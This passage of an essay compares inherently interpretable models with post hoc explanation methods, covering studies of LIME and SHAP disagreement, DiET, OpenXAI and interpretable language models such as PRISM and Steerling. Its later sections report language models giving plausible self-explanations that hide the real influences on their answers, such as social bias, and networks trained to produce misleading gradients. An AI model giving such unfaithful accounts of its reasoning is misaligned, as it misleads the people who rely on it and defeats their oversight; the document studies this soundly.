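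Rudin would want the bank to refuse the model. In the FICO contest, which was about credit, a readable model lost no accuracy, and she names credit scoring as an area her mandate might cover. She told AIhub in 2026 that sellers will keep using black boxes to hide proprietary technology because interpretable models are harder to sell. To change that, she suggests in her 2018 paper paying the developer of a readable model a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She concedes that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

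The tutorial's exception for cases where "all you have is a black box" is much more persuasive when applied to people outside the bank than to the bank itself. The bank chose to buy the model and can go to another vendor. A rejected applicant or a journalist has no such choice, and a post hoc explanation may be the only evidence available to them.

### Who has to show that the gap is real

Neither side holds that black boxes are always or never more accurate. They still disagree about accuracy on particular problems, of which diagnosis from medical images is probably the most important, because the stakes are high and the labels may not be very noisy. The disagreement also depends on what counts as readable. Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and she thinks Breiman saw a trade-off between accuracy and readability partly because he had only linear models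 and the crude decision trees of 1984 in mind. The 2016 decision sets also suggest that the definition of readable matters, because they predicted disease better with longer rules.

The tutorial's rule leaves developers to judge whether an accurate readable model is possible. "If you can build" one, you should, but a developer who has never tried can easily believe that it cannot be done. Rudin describes this as the usual situation, because universities train researchers in deep learning, the standard software offers little for readable models, and belief in the trade-off discourages them from trying. She would therefore put the burden of proof on whoever sells or deploys the black box.

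Rudin's mandate would be hard to comply with, because a company would have to show that no equally accurate interpretable model exists, and a failed search does not show that. Her second, weaker proposal avoids this problem by requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This requirement would also fit Lakkaraju's rule, because a court or a bank cannot decide whether an interpretable model is accurate enough until somebody has built one and published its accuracy.

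## What tests of explanation methods found, 2019 to 2023

Under the tutorial's rule, a developer who cannot build a model that is both accurate and readable uses a post hoc explanation instead, but the explanation helps only if it is right. Lakkaraju's course slides summarise papers she and her co-authors published in 2020, which showed that explanations can hide a model's bias and lead people to trust a model they shouldn't. A more everyday problem is that a loan officer who runs LIME and SHAP on the same refusal may get different reasons from each.

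### Explanations that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. All worked with LIME, SHAP or methods based on gradients, which measure how a prediction responds to tiny changes in each input. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they often found that the explanations conflicted.

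To judge whether explanations disagreed, they looked at which features came top (21 people), whether each feature counted for or against the outcome (19), the order of the top features (18), and the order of particular features such as salary and credit score (16). One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Hardly any of them treated a difference in the scores themselves as disagreement. Twenty-four thought the scores were not comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides up a predicted probability.

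Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top *k* features of two explanations. Suppose the refused applicant gets these two top-three lists:

| Rank | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (against) | Missed payments (against) |
| 2 | Income (in favour) | Age (against) |
| 3 | Debt (against) | Income (in favour) |

Feature agreement is the number of shared features divided by *k*. The lists share missed payments and income, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Sign agreement counts only shared features that have the same sign in both lists. Both features do, so sign agreement is also 2/3. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, which leaves missed payments, so it is 1/3. Signed rank agreement requires the same sign and the same position, so it is also 1/3. The remaining two measures compare how the explanations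 order a set of features chosen by the user.

The researchers then ran six methods on models trained on four data sets: COMPAS records, German loan applications, news articles and photographs. The methods disagreed most on the news articles, where the features are words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants.

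The higher feature agreement on COMPAS is weak evidence that the explanation methods agree. The data have only seven features and the researchers compared the top five, so any two lists must share at least three. Two random lists would score about 0.71 on average.

On photographs, how closely the methods agreed depended on whether the features were regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses sampling, scored regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient-based methods, scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

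Krishna and colleagues' own models for tabular data don't support the usual reason they give for explaining black boxes, that complex models "often achieve higher accuracy than simpler models". Logistic regression, which people can read from its coefficients, matched the neural network's 84% accuracy on COMPAS. On the German loans it scored 74% against the network's 70%, a difference of only eight people among 200 test cases. Under the tutorial's rule, a developer would have no reason to deploy the network and then explain it for either data set.

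### How people chose between them

In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners each compared five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. In 68% of their responses, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Whenever they saw any disagreement, they had to say which explanation they would rely on, or that it depended. They picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the options, and Gradient × Input, a gradient-based method, only 7% of the time.

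Their reasons had little to do with the network. About a third favoured a method for its theory or because its paper was more recent, another third chose the explanation that matched their intuition, and 23% said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition is probably the most dangerous. A bank uses explanations partly to find out whether its model does something unexpected, such as relying on postcodes, and an officer who keeps the explanation that looks sensible will discard the one that reveals it.

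Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of 14 people. The sample is small, but those 12 probably had no better procedure available in 2022.

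### Why the methods disagree

Two explanations can conflict without either being wrong. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight common methods are all local linear approximations of the black box. Each one looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

E[ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from *Z*.

Here *f* is the black box, *x*₀ is the case to explain, and ξ is a random change to that case. The distribution *Z* sets the neighbourhood, meaning which changes the method considers, and the loss ℓ measures the mismatch between *f* and *g*. The methods differ only in *Z* and ℓ:

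| Method | Changes it makes to the case | What it tries to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Adds random noise | Predictions |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Gradients |
| Vanilla Gradients | Adds noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales all inputs by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | Scales all inputs by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |
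| LIME | Switches features off, with one set of weights | Predictions |
| KernelSHAP | Switches features off, with Shapley weights | Predictions |
| Occlusion | Works on one feature at a time | Predictions |

A black box with a single input shows how much these choices matter. Let *f*(*x*) = *x*³, and explain its prediction at *x* = 0. The gradient is 3*x*², which is 0 at that point, so Vanilla Gradients gives the input no importance. Now fit the least-squares line through the origin over the interval from −1 to 1. Its slope is

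∫*x*·*x*³ d*x* / ∫*x*² d*x* = (2/5) / (2/3) = 3/5,

and the input suddenly matters a good deal. Matching gradients over the same interval gives a slope of 1, because 3*x*² averages 1 there.

Each explanation is right for its own neighbourhood and loss. The flat line's mean squared error is about 8,000 times smaller than that of the line with slope 3/5 when *x* is between −0.1 and 0.1, but about six times as large when *x* is between −1 and 1. An applicant who can change *x* only slightly therefore needs the flat line, while an auditor comparing very different applicants needs the sloped one.

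Han and colleagues generalise this in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If *d* is the smallest maximum loss that a linear model can have over all inputs, then any linear explanation, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, has a maximum loss of at least *d* in some other neighbourhood. For *x*³ between −1 and 1, the line with the smallest maximum error is ¾*x*, which is off by 1/4 at its worst points. With squared error, *d* is therefore 1/16, and every line is off by at least 1/4 somewhere in that range. If the black box is itself linear, *d* is 0 and the theorem sets no limit on how well an explanation can fit.

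The theorem rules out an explanation that is best for every purpose, so a user has to decide which changes to the case matter before choosing a method. LIME could still be accurate for applicants close to the one who was refused. The proof finds an input where the explanation does badly and builds a neighbourhood containing it, but that neighbourhood may not interest anyone.

Tests of explanations can also give conflicting results. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy and checked how well each method identified features that hardly affected the prediction. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best.

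Han and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing a method, which is that if the black box is linear, the method should recover it exactly. Suppose a linear credit score falls by 0.5 for every thousand dollars of debt, and the applicant owes four thousand. Vanilla Gradients gives debt a score of −0.5, which is the model's weight. LIME and KernelSHAP, in the form Han and colleagues analyse, give −2, the weight multiplied by the debt. Han and colleagues count this as a failure on continuous data. That seems harsh, since −2 is how much the debt contributed to the credit score, which is a reasonable thing to ask. In their 2020 tutorial, Lakkaraju and colleagues had presented the two kinds of score as separate ideas, calling the first sensitivity and the second attribution.

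The rule is of limited help to the bank with a vendor's secret model. The bank can only query the model and cannot compute its gradients, so C-LIME is the only method it can use among those that pass the rule for continuous data. For discrete inputs, such as a number of past arrests, Han and colleagues found none of the eight methods suitable.

### Repair or give up?

Rudin could use these results to strengthen her case for abandoning post hoc explanation. Her 2018 argument depended on explanations being wrong in places that nobody can identify. In the online study, even people who knew the methods chose between conflicting explanations for reasons unrelated to the model.

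The local approximation framework explains some of these conflicts, which disappear once the user states the question. It does not explain other failures. Lakkaraju's slides describe a test in which researchers replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, and the heat maps from some explanation methods barely changed. If a heat map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, the user cannot learn much from it about what the trained network learned.

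These failures do not show that every explanation is useless or that nobody can improve the methods. Krishna and colleagues called for better ways to measure explanations and suggested that researchers might rethink the problem from scratch. Lakkaraju's group mostly tried to fix the existing methods.

LIME samples its variants at random, so running it twice on the same applicant can produce two different explanations, especially when the sample is small. To address this, Slack, Hilgard, Singh and Lakkaraju introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020). These methods give each feature a range of plausible scores. For example, an officer might learn that the importance of missed payments has a 95% chance of lying between two values.

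The methods treat the fit as a Bayesian regression, so the central estimates come from the same equations as in LIME and SHAP. The user can choose how wide a range is acceptable, and the methods estimate how many variants they need. They can also pick the variants whose predictions are most uncertain, which means fewer queries to a slow or expensive black box.

This is an improvement, since an officer can see when an explanation rests on too few samples. But a narrow range doesn't mean the neighbourhood suits the question. In the *x*³ example, a Bayesian fit to 1,000 points spread evenly between −1 and 1, with a weak prior, would put the slope between about 0.58 and 0.62. That range is precise but would badly mislead someone who wanted to know the effect of a tiny change at 0, where the slope is 0.

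The group's other repair was a common set of tests. *OpenXAI* (2022) is an open-source collection of data sets, explanation methods, measures and public leaderboards. Lakkaraju's slides count 22 measures of three kinds:

- Faithfulness: how closely an explanation's ranking matches the true importance of the features, where researchers know it, or how much the prediction moves when they remove the top features.
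- Stability: how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.
- Fairness: whether explanations are less faithful or less stable for one group of people than for another.

Shared tests let a developer choose an explanation method by its results instead of choosing SHAP because it is popular. They also make it harder for the inventor of a new method to report only favorable comparisons. But researchers usually know the true importance of features only for models they can already read. For a real black box, they have to remove or alter features, and Han and colleagues found that which method performs best depends largely on the kind of alteration. A high leaderboard rank is therefore useful to the bank only if the test resembles the bank's own question.

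In slides that recommend OpenXAI, Lakkaraju says researchers still have no clear account of "which methods (if any)" are correct or useful under what conditions. She also leaves open whether any explanation can guarantee faithfulness, stability and fairness at once.

### Doubts about readable models

A similar question arises in the slides about some of the models Lakkaraju lists as inherently interpretable. Her list includes rules and additive models, but also neural networks with attention or prototype layers. In a translation network, attention weights are numbers that set how much each word of the original contributes to the next word of the translation. A reader could easily take these weights as an explanation of the network's output.

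On a slide, Lakkaraju asks whether attention weights and prototypes are always meaningful, whether attention weights track other measures of importance, and whether different weights would change the prediction. She answers "No!!" and cites a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace. If quite different weights lead to the same prediction, the network's weights are poor evidence of why it made that prediction.

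Prototype layers matter more for the comparison with Rudin, because her bird-identifying networks use them. When such a network compares a bird with its training photographs, the comparison is part of the calculation, unlike a LIME score. But the network measures similarity with features it learned in earlier layers, which people cannot read, so it might match two wings by their lighting when a person assumes it matched their feathers. Lakkaraju notes that researchers have tested these interpretations even less than they have tested post hoc explanations.

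Her doubt applies to image problems, where short rules are not an option and Rudin most needs a readable network. It does not extend to a decision set or CORELS's three rules, because the rules a person reads there are the whole model.

Even a fully readable model may not help people notice its mistakes. In an experiment described in the slides, online workers could not use the coefficients of a linear model of house prices to diagnose its errors. Krishna and colleagues cite a finding that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at catching mistakes. Rudin's engineers in New York did find errors by reading their model, but they knew the electrical grid well. Reading a model directly avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations, but users may still not know enough to challenge the model.

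### What later work confirmed and revised

Later theoretical work has been more critical of explanation methods than Lakkaraju's group was in 2022. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a local explanation reveals nothing definite about a model unless the user also knows that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. For example, the gradient of *x*³ at 0 is 0, but so is the gradient of a constant function or of 1,000*x*³. If the developer guarantees that the slope stays below 0.03 within 0.1 of the input, the user knows that changing the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.003.

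This makes the exception in the no-free-lunch theorem, a black box simple enough for the explanation to capture, close to a general requirement. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) reports a similar point from a workshop talk, that SHAP provably works for simple additive models but averages over too many interactions in complex models to be meaningful.

The 2025 result supports Rudin in the case of the vendor's secret model, since the bank would need the vendor to vouch for how the model behaves near each applicant. It does not quite justify giving up on explanations, because a complicated model can be simple around one applicant, and a vendor or regulator could test whether it is. The paper leaves open whether explanations with such extra information could become good enough for high-risk uses or whether people should abandon them.

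Researchers have also kept finding faults in explanation methods. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) added an irrelevant feature to synthetic test data and made it correlate with the model's output, without changing how the model decides. LIME, SHAP and other methods shifted importance towards the new feature. Their proposed correction reduced their measure of this error by only 1.8% on average.

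Studies of doctors are more mixed on whether explanations lead people to trust models too much. In a study that the University of Michigan described, clinicians diagnosed about 73% of cases correctly on their own. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 points when they saw predictions and explanations from a sound model, and by somewhat less when they saw predictions alone. The researchers had hoped that explanations would also help clinicians spot bad advice, but they did not. In *Evaluating Clinical Utility of AI and Explanation to Grade Glioma*, physicians' accuracy in grading brain tumours rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

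A larger study of skin diagnosis suggests that the danger depends on who reads the explanation. A team that included Daneshjou and Ghassemi (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lay people became more accurate largely because they deferred to the system. They trusted explanations written by a language model whether right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Incorrect advice did not mislead the physicians in the same way, but they did best with the prediction alone, as HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports. The lay people's results confirm the earlier warning about unwarranted trust, while the explanations seem to have distracted the physicians more than misled them.

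## Training models to be explainable, and the problem of language models, 2023 to 2026

BayesLIME and OpenXAI tried to improve or test explanations of a black box without changing it. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) also retrained the black box. They argued that many feature attributions are wrong because of how a model reacts when an explanation method erases part of its input. Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels, and a method tests whether the sky matters by painting it grey. No training image had a flat grey sky, so the network's prediction may change even though it doesn't normally depend on the sky. The method then reports that the sky was important.

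Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), the remedy Lakkaraju and her coauthors proposed, adjusts the network until erasing the irrelevant parts of an image no longer affects its predictions. They hoped to combine the convenience of post hoc explanation with the faithfulness of an inherently interpretable model.

### Fitting the model to its explanations

The explanation in DiET is a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a 1 if it matters and a 0 if it doesn't. Pixels marked 0 get a filler colour *q*, so the masked picture is *m*·*x* + (1 − *m*)·*q*. DiET looks for the mask with the fewest 1s that satisfies

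E‖*f*(*m*·*x* + (1 − *m*)·*q*) − *f*(*x*)‖₁ ≤ ε,

where *f* gives the probability of each class, E averages over filler colours, and ε is the change in output that the user will tolerate. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the network is 90% sure that a picture shows a camel. With the sky and the camel's legs painted over, it is 88% sure. Both class probabilities have moved by 0.02, which makes 0.04 in total, so the mask can drop the sky and the legs. If painting over the sand as well brings the figure down to 70%, the sand has to stay, and the user learns that the network relies partly on the background.

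A good mask requires a network that tolerates the filler colour, and training such a network requires knowing which pixels it may ignore. DiET therefore alternates between the two:

1. Make a copy of the black box, and start with masks that keep every pixel.
2. Hold the copy fixed and shrink each picture's mask for as long as the prediction stays nearly the same.
3. Round the masks to 1s and 0s.
4. Hold the masks fixed and retrain the copy, so that it gives the same output for the masked and the full picture and still agrees with the original black box.
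5. Repeat, allowing the masks fewer pixels each time.

Bhalla and colleagues tried this on image networks where they mostly knew what a correct explanation should highlight. One data set hid a large digit among small decoy digits and noise. Another consisted of chest X-rays for diagnosing pneumonia, with a barely visible patch of noise added to every healthy case. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers moved the patch to the pneumonia cases, which showed that the network had learned to look only for the patch. A correct explanation therefore had to highlight only the patch. Each score below is the number of pixels shared by the explanation and the true region, divided by the total number of pixels in either, so 1 is perfect.

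| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad (gradient-based) | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient-based) | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| B-cos (an inherently interpretable network) | 0.465 | Training did not converge |

On the X-rays, DiET's score means roughly nine in ten of the pixels it highlighted were correct. A third data set, photographs of faces sorted by hair colour, had no known answer. Covering the 40% of pixels that DiET ranked lowest in these photographs left accuracy at 96.7%, while covering the 40% it ranked highest cut accuracy to 56.9%. DiET also scored much higher than FullGrad when the researchers trained networks to produce misleading gradients, as a company might if it wanted to hide something. DiET's X-ray score fell to 0.631, and FullGrad's fell to 0.004.

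The abstract gives a familiar reason for not starting with an interpretable model, that such models "often exhibit poor predictive performance due to their limited expressive power". The experiments hardly test this. B-cos failed to train on the X-rays, which supports the claim a little, but on the digits its explanations were as good as DiET's. Rudin's evidence against the trade-off came mostly from tabular data with meaningful features, so the two sides are largely discussing different kinds of data.

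Bhalla and colleagues also proved that the smallest mask recovers exactly the informative part of a picture, but only under strong assumptions. The network must be the best possible predictor for the data and robust to the chosen filler, and the informative part must contain no duplication. If an X-ray shows two signs of pneumonia and either one is enough for the diagnosis, the smallest mask can keep one and drop the other, and a doctor would wrongly conclude that the second sign played no part.

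I think the assumption of a perfect predictor matters more, because it hides a change in what counts as a correct explanation. In the theorem, an explanation is correct if it highlights the part of the picture that carries information about the label. But a badly trained network may rely on a meaningless smudge, and a faithful explanation of that network should highlight the smudge.

A DiET explanation also describes the retrained copy. The copy gave the same label as the original on at least 99.5% of pictures, but, as with the rules MUSE produces, matching labels do not prove matching reasons. A hospital can avoid the problem by replacing the original with the copy. A bank with a vendor's secret model cannot, because DiET needs access to the model and its training data. (A small test with 1,500 unlabelled pictures in place of the full training set worked nearly as well.)

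### A case against both approaches

A year later Lakkaraju co-wrote a much broader criticism of existing methods with Andreas Madsen, Siva Reddy and Sarath Chandar, all at the Mila research institute in Montreal. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) states that "neither paradigm has been fruitful", meaning neither inherently interpretable models nor post hoc explanations.

Part of their case against interpretable models is that most companies lack the staff to design one, so they choose between a basic model such as a decision tree, which the paper calls uncompetitive, and a ready-made neural network. This describes what companies do now, and Rudin would reply that they should do something else. The claim that basic models are uncompetitive is also too sweeping for the lending and bail data discussed earlier, on which simple models did about as well as complicated ones.

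Their technical objection is stronger and resembles the doubt in Lakkaraju's slides about attention and prototype layers. Many supposedly interpretable networks are readable only in part. A neural module network, for example, answers a question by writing a small program such as "find the players, filter them, take the largest number". Anyone can read the program, but each step is itself a neural network, and there is little guarantee that the step called "filter" filters anything.

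Madsen and colleagues argue against post hoc explanation by describing a cycle in which researchers propose a method, others adopt it, and somebody then shows that it is unfaithful. Besides feature attributions, they discuss probing, which checks whether a network's internal numbers encode something like parts of speech. Probes found such patterns just as strongly in untrained networks. They accept that nobody can prove a good post hoc method will never appear, but they doubt that anyone could recognise one without some guarantee of faithfulness.

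They suggest three other directions, all of which start with a flexible network and train it to be explainable:

- Train the model so that an explanation method becomes faithful to it. DiET is one of their examples. In some earlier versions a second network chose which features to show, and it learned to pass on the answer through its choice, for instance by showing one corner for cats and another for dogs.
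- Train the model so that anyone can measure faithfulness. If the model sees incomplete inputs during training, a tester can later delete the words an explanation calls important and trust the result. A computer can then search for the explanation that scores best.
- Train the model to explain itself, as chatbots already appear to do. Madsen and colleagues consider this dangerous without solid evidence of faithfulness, and they knew of no way to achieve it.

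The paper is less critical of the older approaches than its title suggests. It concedes that both will always have some uses, and that a company choosing a model for its readability deserves only praise if it also measures faithfulness. It also accepts that a case can be made for using interpretable models for critical decisions and post hoc explanations where someone can check the result, as in drug discovery. That division is close to the tutorial's rule and, on critical decisions, to Rudin's position. The paper also cites Rudin for the point that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, which is in tension with the previous year's DiET paper.

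Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) addresses the use that the position paper leaves open. Oh mainly answers Rudin and the medical researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, and cites Madsen and colleagues only for the complaint that researchers keep taking faithfulness for granted. Oh argues that scientists routinely learn from simplified models, so an approximate explanation can be valuable if its users know its limits and test what it suggests.

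The main example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanations of a neural network highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin. The researchers then measured the distances and found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass. The finding is based on those measurements, so it would hold even if the explanations were wrong about the network.

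This is a good defence of post hoc methods in science, but it doesn't apply to the refused loan. The loan officer has no equivalent of the distance measurement, and the applicant wants to know what the bank's model did. Oh limits the argument to open models used for scientific discovery, which excludes the vendor's secret score, and also leaves out generative models.

Oh also argues, more generally, that an interpretable model simplifies the world in the same way that an explanation simplifies a black box. I don't find the comparison convincing for decisions about people, because a page of lending rules can fully explain why the bank refused a loan even if it predicts repayment poorly.

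### When a language model explains itself

Language models make the problem harder because they will generate an explanation for any answer on request. In her interview with AI2050, a research fellowship programme that chose her as a fellow in 2023, Lakkaraju called them "deceptively explainable". She said that doctors who see a model's self-explanation often recognise the factors they would have used. But when researchers change those factors, the answer may stay the same.

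Suppose a bank asks a language model to assess a loan application, and the model recommends refusal, giving missed payments as the reason. The loan officer deletes the missed payments and asks again several times. If the model still recommends refusal every time, the missed payments did not decide the case. Such a misleading explanation defeats the purpose Lakkaraju gives for explanations, which is to help a person decide when to overrule a fallible tool. An officer relying on that explanation would have checked the payment record, found it accurate, and let the refusal stand.

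The failure did not surprise her. Companies train these models on the answers people prefer, and the training data includes plenty of medical literature about what doctors look for. Madsen and colleagues similarly argue that the people who write or rate example explanations cannot see how the model works, so training rewards explanations that sound right. They cite *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, a 2024 paper by Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, on how an explanation can be plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, without being faithful to what the model did. A LIME score can also mislead, but it at least comes from querying the model about altered inputs, whereas nothing forces a self-explanation to depend on how the model reached its answer.

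Later tests confirm this danger. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) used a second language model to rewrite questions with one concept changed at a time, estimated how much each concept affected the answer, and compared these effects with the concepts that the explanations implied were important. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid its influence. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

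More recent evidence is more favourable to self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well other models could predict a language model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations helped for every model tested, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they reduced the number of wrong predictions by about a third.

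These results are compatible with Matton's, because an explanation can describe a model's usual behaviour well and still leave out a bias that changes the answer for a few people. An auditor could learn something about how a lending model generally behaves from its self-explanations, but an applicant who suspects discrimination should not rely on them.

It is unclear whether larger models will fix this. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) reports that faithfulness improved with size within each family of models, on every measure it used. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that the weakest models explained themselves badly, but that beyond a modest size, further increases made little consistent difference. It describes Matton's results as pointing the other way.

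*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations, partly because a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same question on different runs. A single changed answer therefore proves little. Testers could address this problem by running each question many times, so I take it as a reason for larger tests more than a reason to stop testing.

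### Language models built to be interpretable

If self-explanations are unreliable, Rudin's usual advice would be to build an interpretable model instead. But in her August 2026 interview with AIhub, she said that nobody yet knows how to do this for language models. Two papers from the same summer describe attempts, and Lakkaraju co-wrote one of them.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, present a design called PRISM. Lakkaraju's other co-author was Julius Adebayo, who taught the 2020 tutorial with her and now works at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models. PRISM keeps most of an ordinary language model and changes the last stage, where the model turns an internal vector *z* into a score for every possible next word. It rewrites the vector as

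*z* = Σ *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ + *r*,

where each *p*ᵢ is a prototype, a vector that training pulls towards a cluster of similar passages. The weight *a*ᵢ is how strongly the prototype applies, and *r* is whatever the prototypes fail to capture. Only a few prototypes are active at once, and no weight is negative. Because the final step is linear, the score for each word is the sum of the prototypes' contributions and the remainder's.

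One small PRISM model, trained on children's stories, had to predict the word after "with a little" in a sentence about mending something. One prototype raised the score of "bit", as in "a little bit". Another favoured practical words such as "help" and "work", and a third favoured "love" and "care". A user can look up the training passages closest to each prototype. Removing the prototypes from models like this one damaged their predictions far more than removing the remainder, so the predictions depended mostly on the readable part at this last stage.

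Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary models of the same size on seven standard tests. Guessing would score about 36% on average.

| Model size | Training text (tokens) | Ordinary model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 10 billion, FineWeb | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| 350 million | 10 billion, FineWeb | 46.20% | 44.88% |
| 760 million | 10 billion, FineWeb | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| 1.6 billion | 10 billion, FineWeb | 48.89% | 48.95% |
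| 1.6 billion | 10 billion, Nemotron | 49.67% | 47.32% |
| 1.6 billion | 50 billion, Nemotron | Not reported | 49.75% |

PRISM scores at most about 2.4 points below the ordinary model, but on the Nemotron text that gap is about a sixth of the ordinary model's lead over guessing. PRISM needed five times as much text to close it, and an ordinary model would presumably have improved with the extra text too. The larger model's equal score on FineWeb is more encouraging, though it came from a later run with more prototypes and fewer of them active at once.

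In return, users get some control. Ley and colleagues identified 86 of 16,384 prototypes as associated with sexual content and suppressed them. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, the average score for such content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, with no loss of quality, according to a language model acting as judge. They also added prototypes to an already trained model. These prototypes matched real text much less closely, scoring at most 0.473, compared with 0.987 in a model built with them from the start. For this design, at least, adapting a finished black box worked much less well than building the model to be interpretable.

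The objection that Lakkaraju and her co-authors raised in 2024 still applies to PRISM. Only the last stage is readable, and the many layers that decide which prototypes apply are as opaque as before. Ley and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose putting prototypes in the earlier layers. Their method also explains one word at a time. A 200-word refusal letter would come with at least 200 separate explanations, and they leave open how to combine these into one explanation of the whole letter.

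Adebayo is also the last author of the second paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, a team of nine at Guide Labs. Madsen was the first author of the 2024 position paper. Lakkaraju is not one of the nine. The team's largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens of text.

Steerling's scores pass through named concepts instead of prototypes. The team first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad ones such as sports to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting, and labelled the training text with them. A layer near the end of the model splits each word's score into contributions from these known concepts, about three times as many unknown concepts that the model learns on its own, and a remainder. Steerling is also trained to fill in masked words, so it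 can handle input that a tester has partly blanked out. DiET tried to achieve the same thing by retraining.

Steerling's average benchmark scores came within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The team also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer and concluded that the performance lost to this layer stays fixed as models grow. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the concept layer made up about 89% of all parameters in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling. The team acknowledges that this held the smallest models back and made the improvement with size look steeper.

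On the main measure of interpretability, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to Steerling's scores, but that figure includes the unknown concepts, which have no human labels. For the known concepts, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words it promotes, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs call a model "inherently interpretable" if people can reliably answer particular questions about it, such as which concepts raised the score of a word, even if they cannot understand the entire model. By this definition, both papers make real progress on what Rudin said nobody knows how to do, though her remark still holds if an interpretable model must fit on a sheet of paper. A loan officer using Steerling could see that a concept such as "missed payments" had pushed the model towards the word "refuse", but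 not how the earlier layers had derived that concept from the application.
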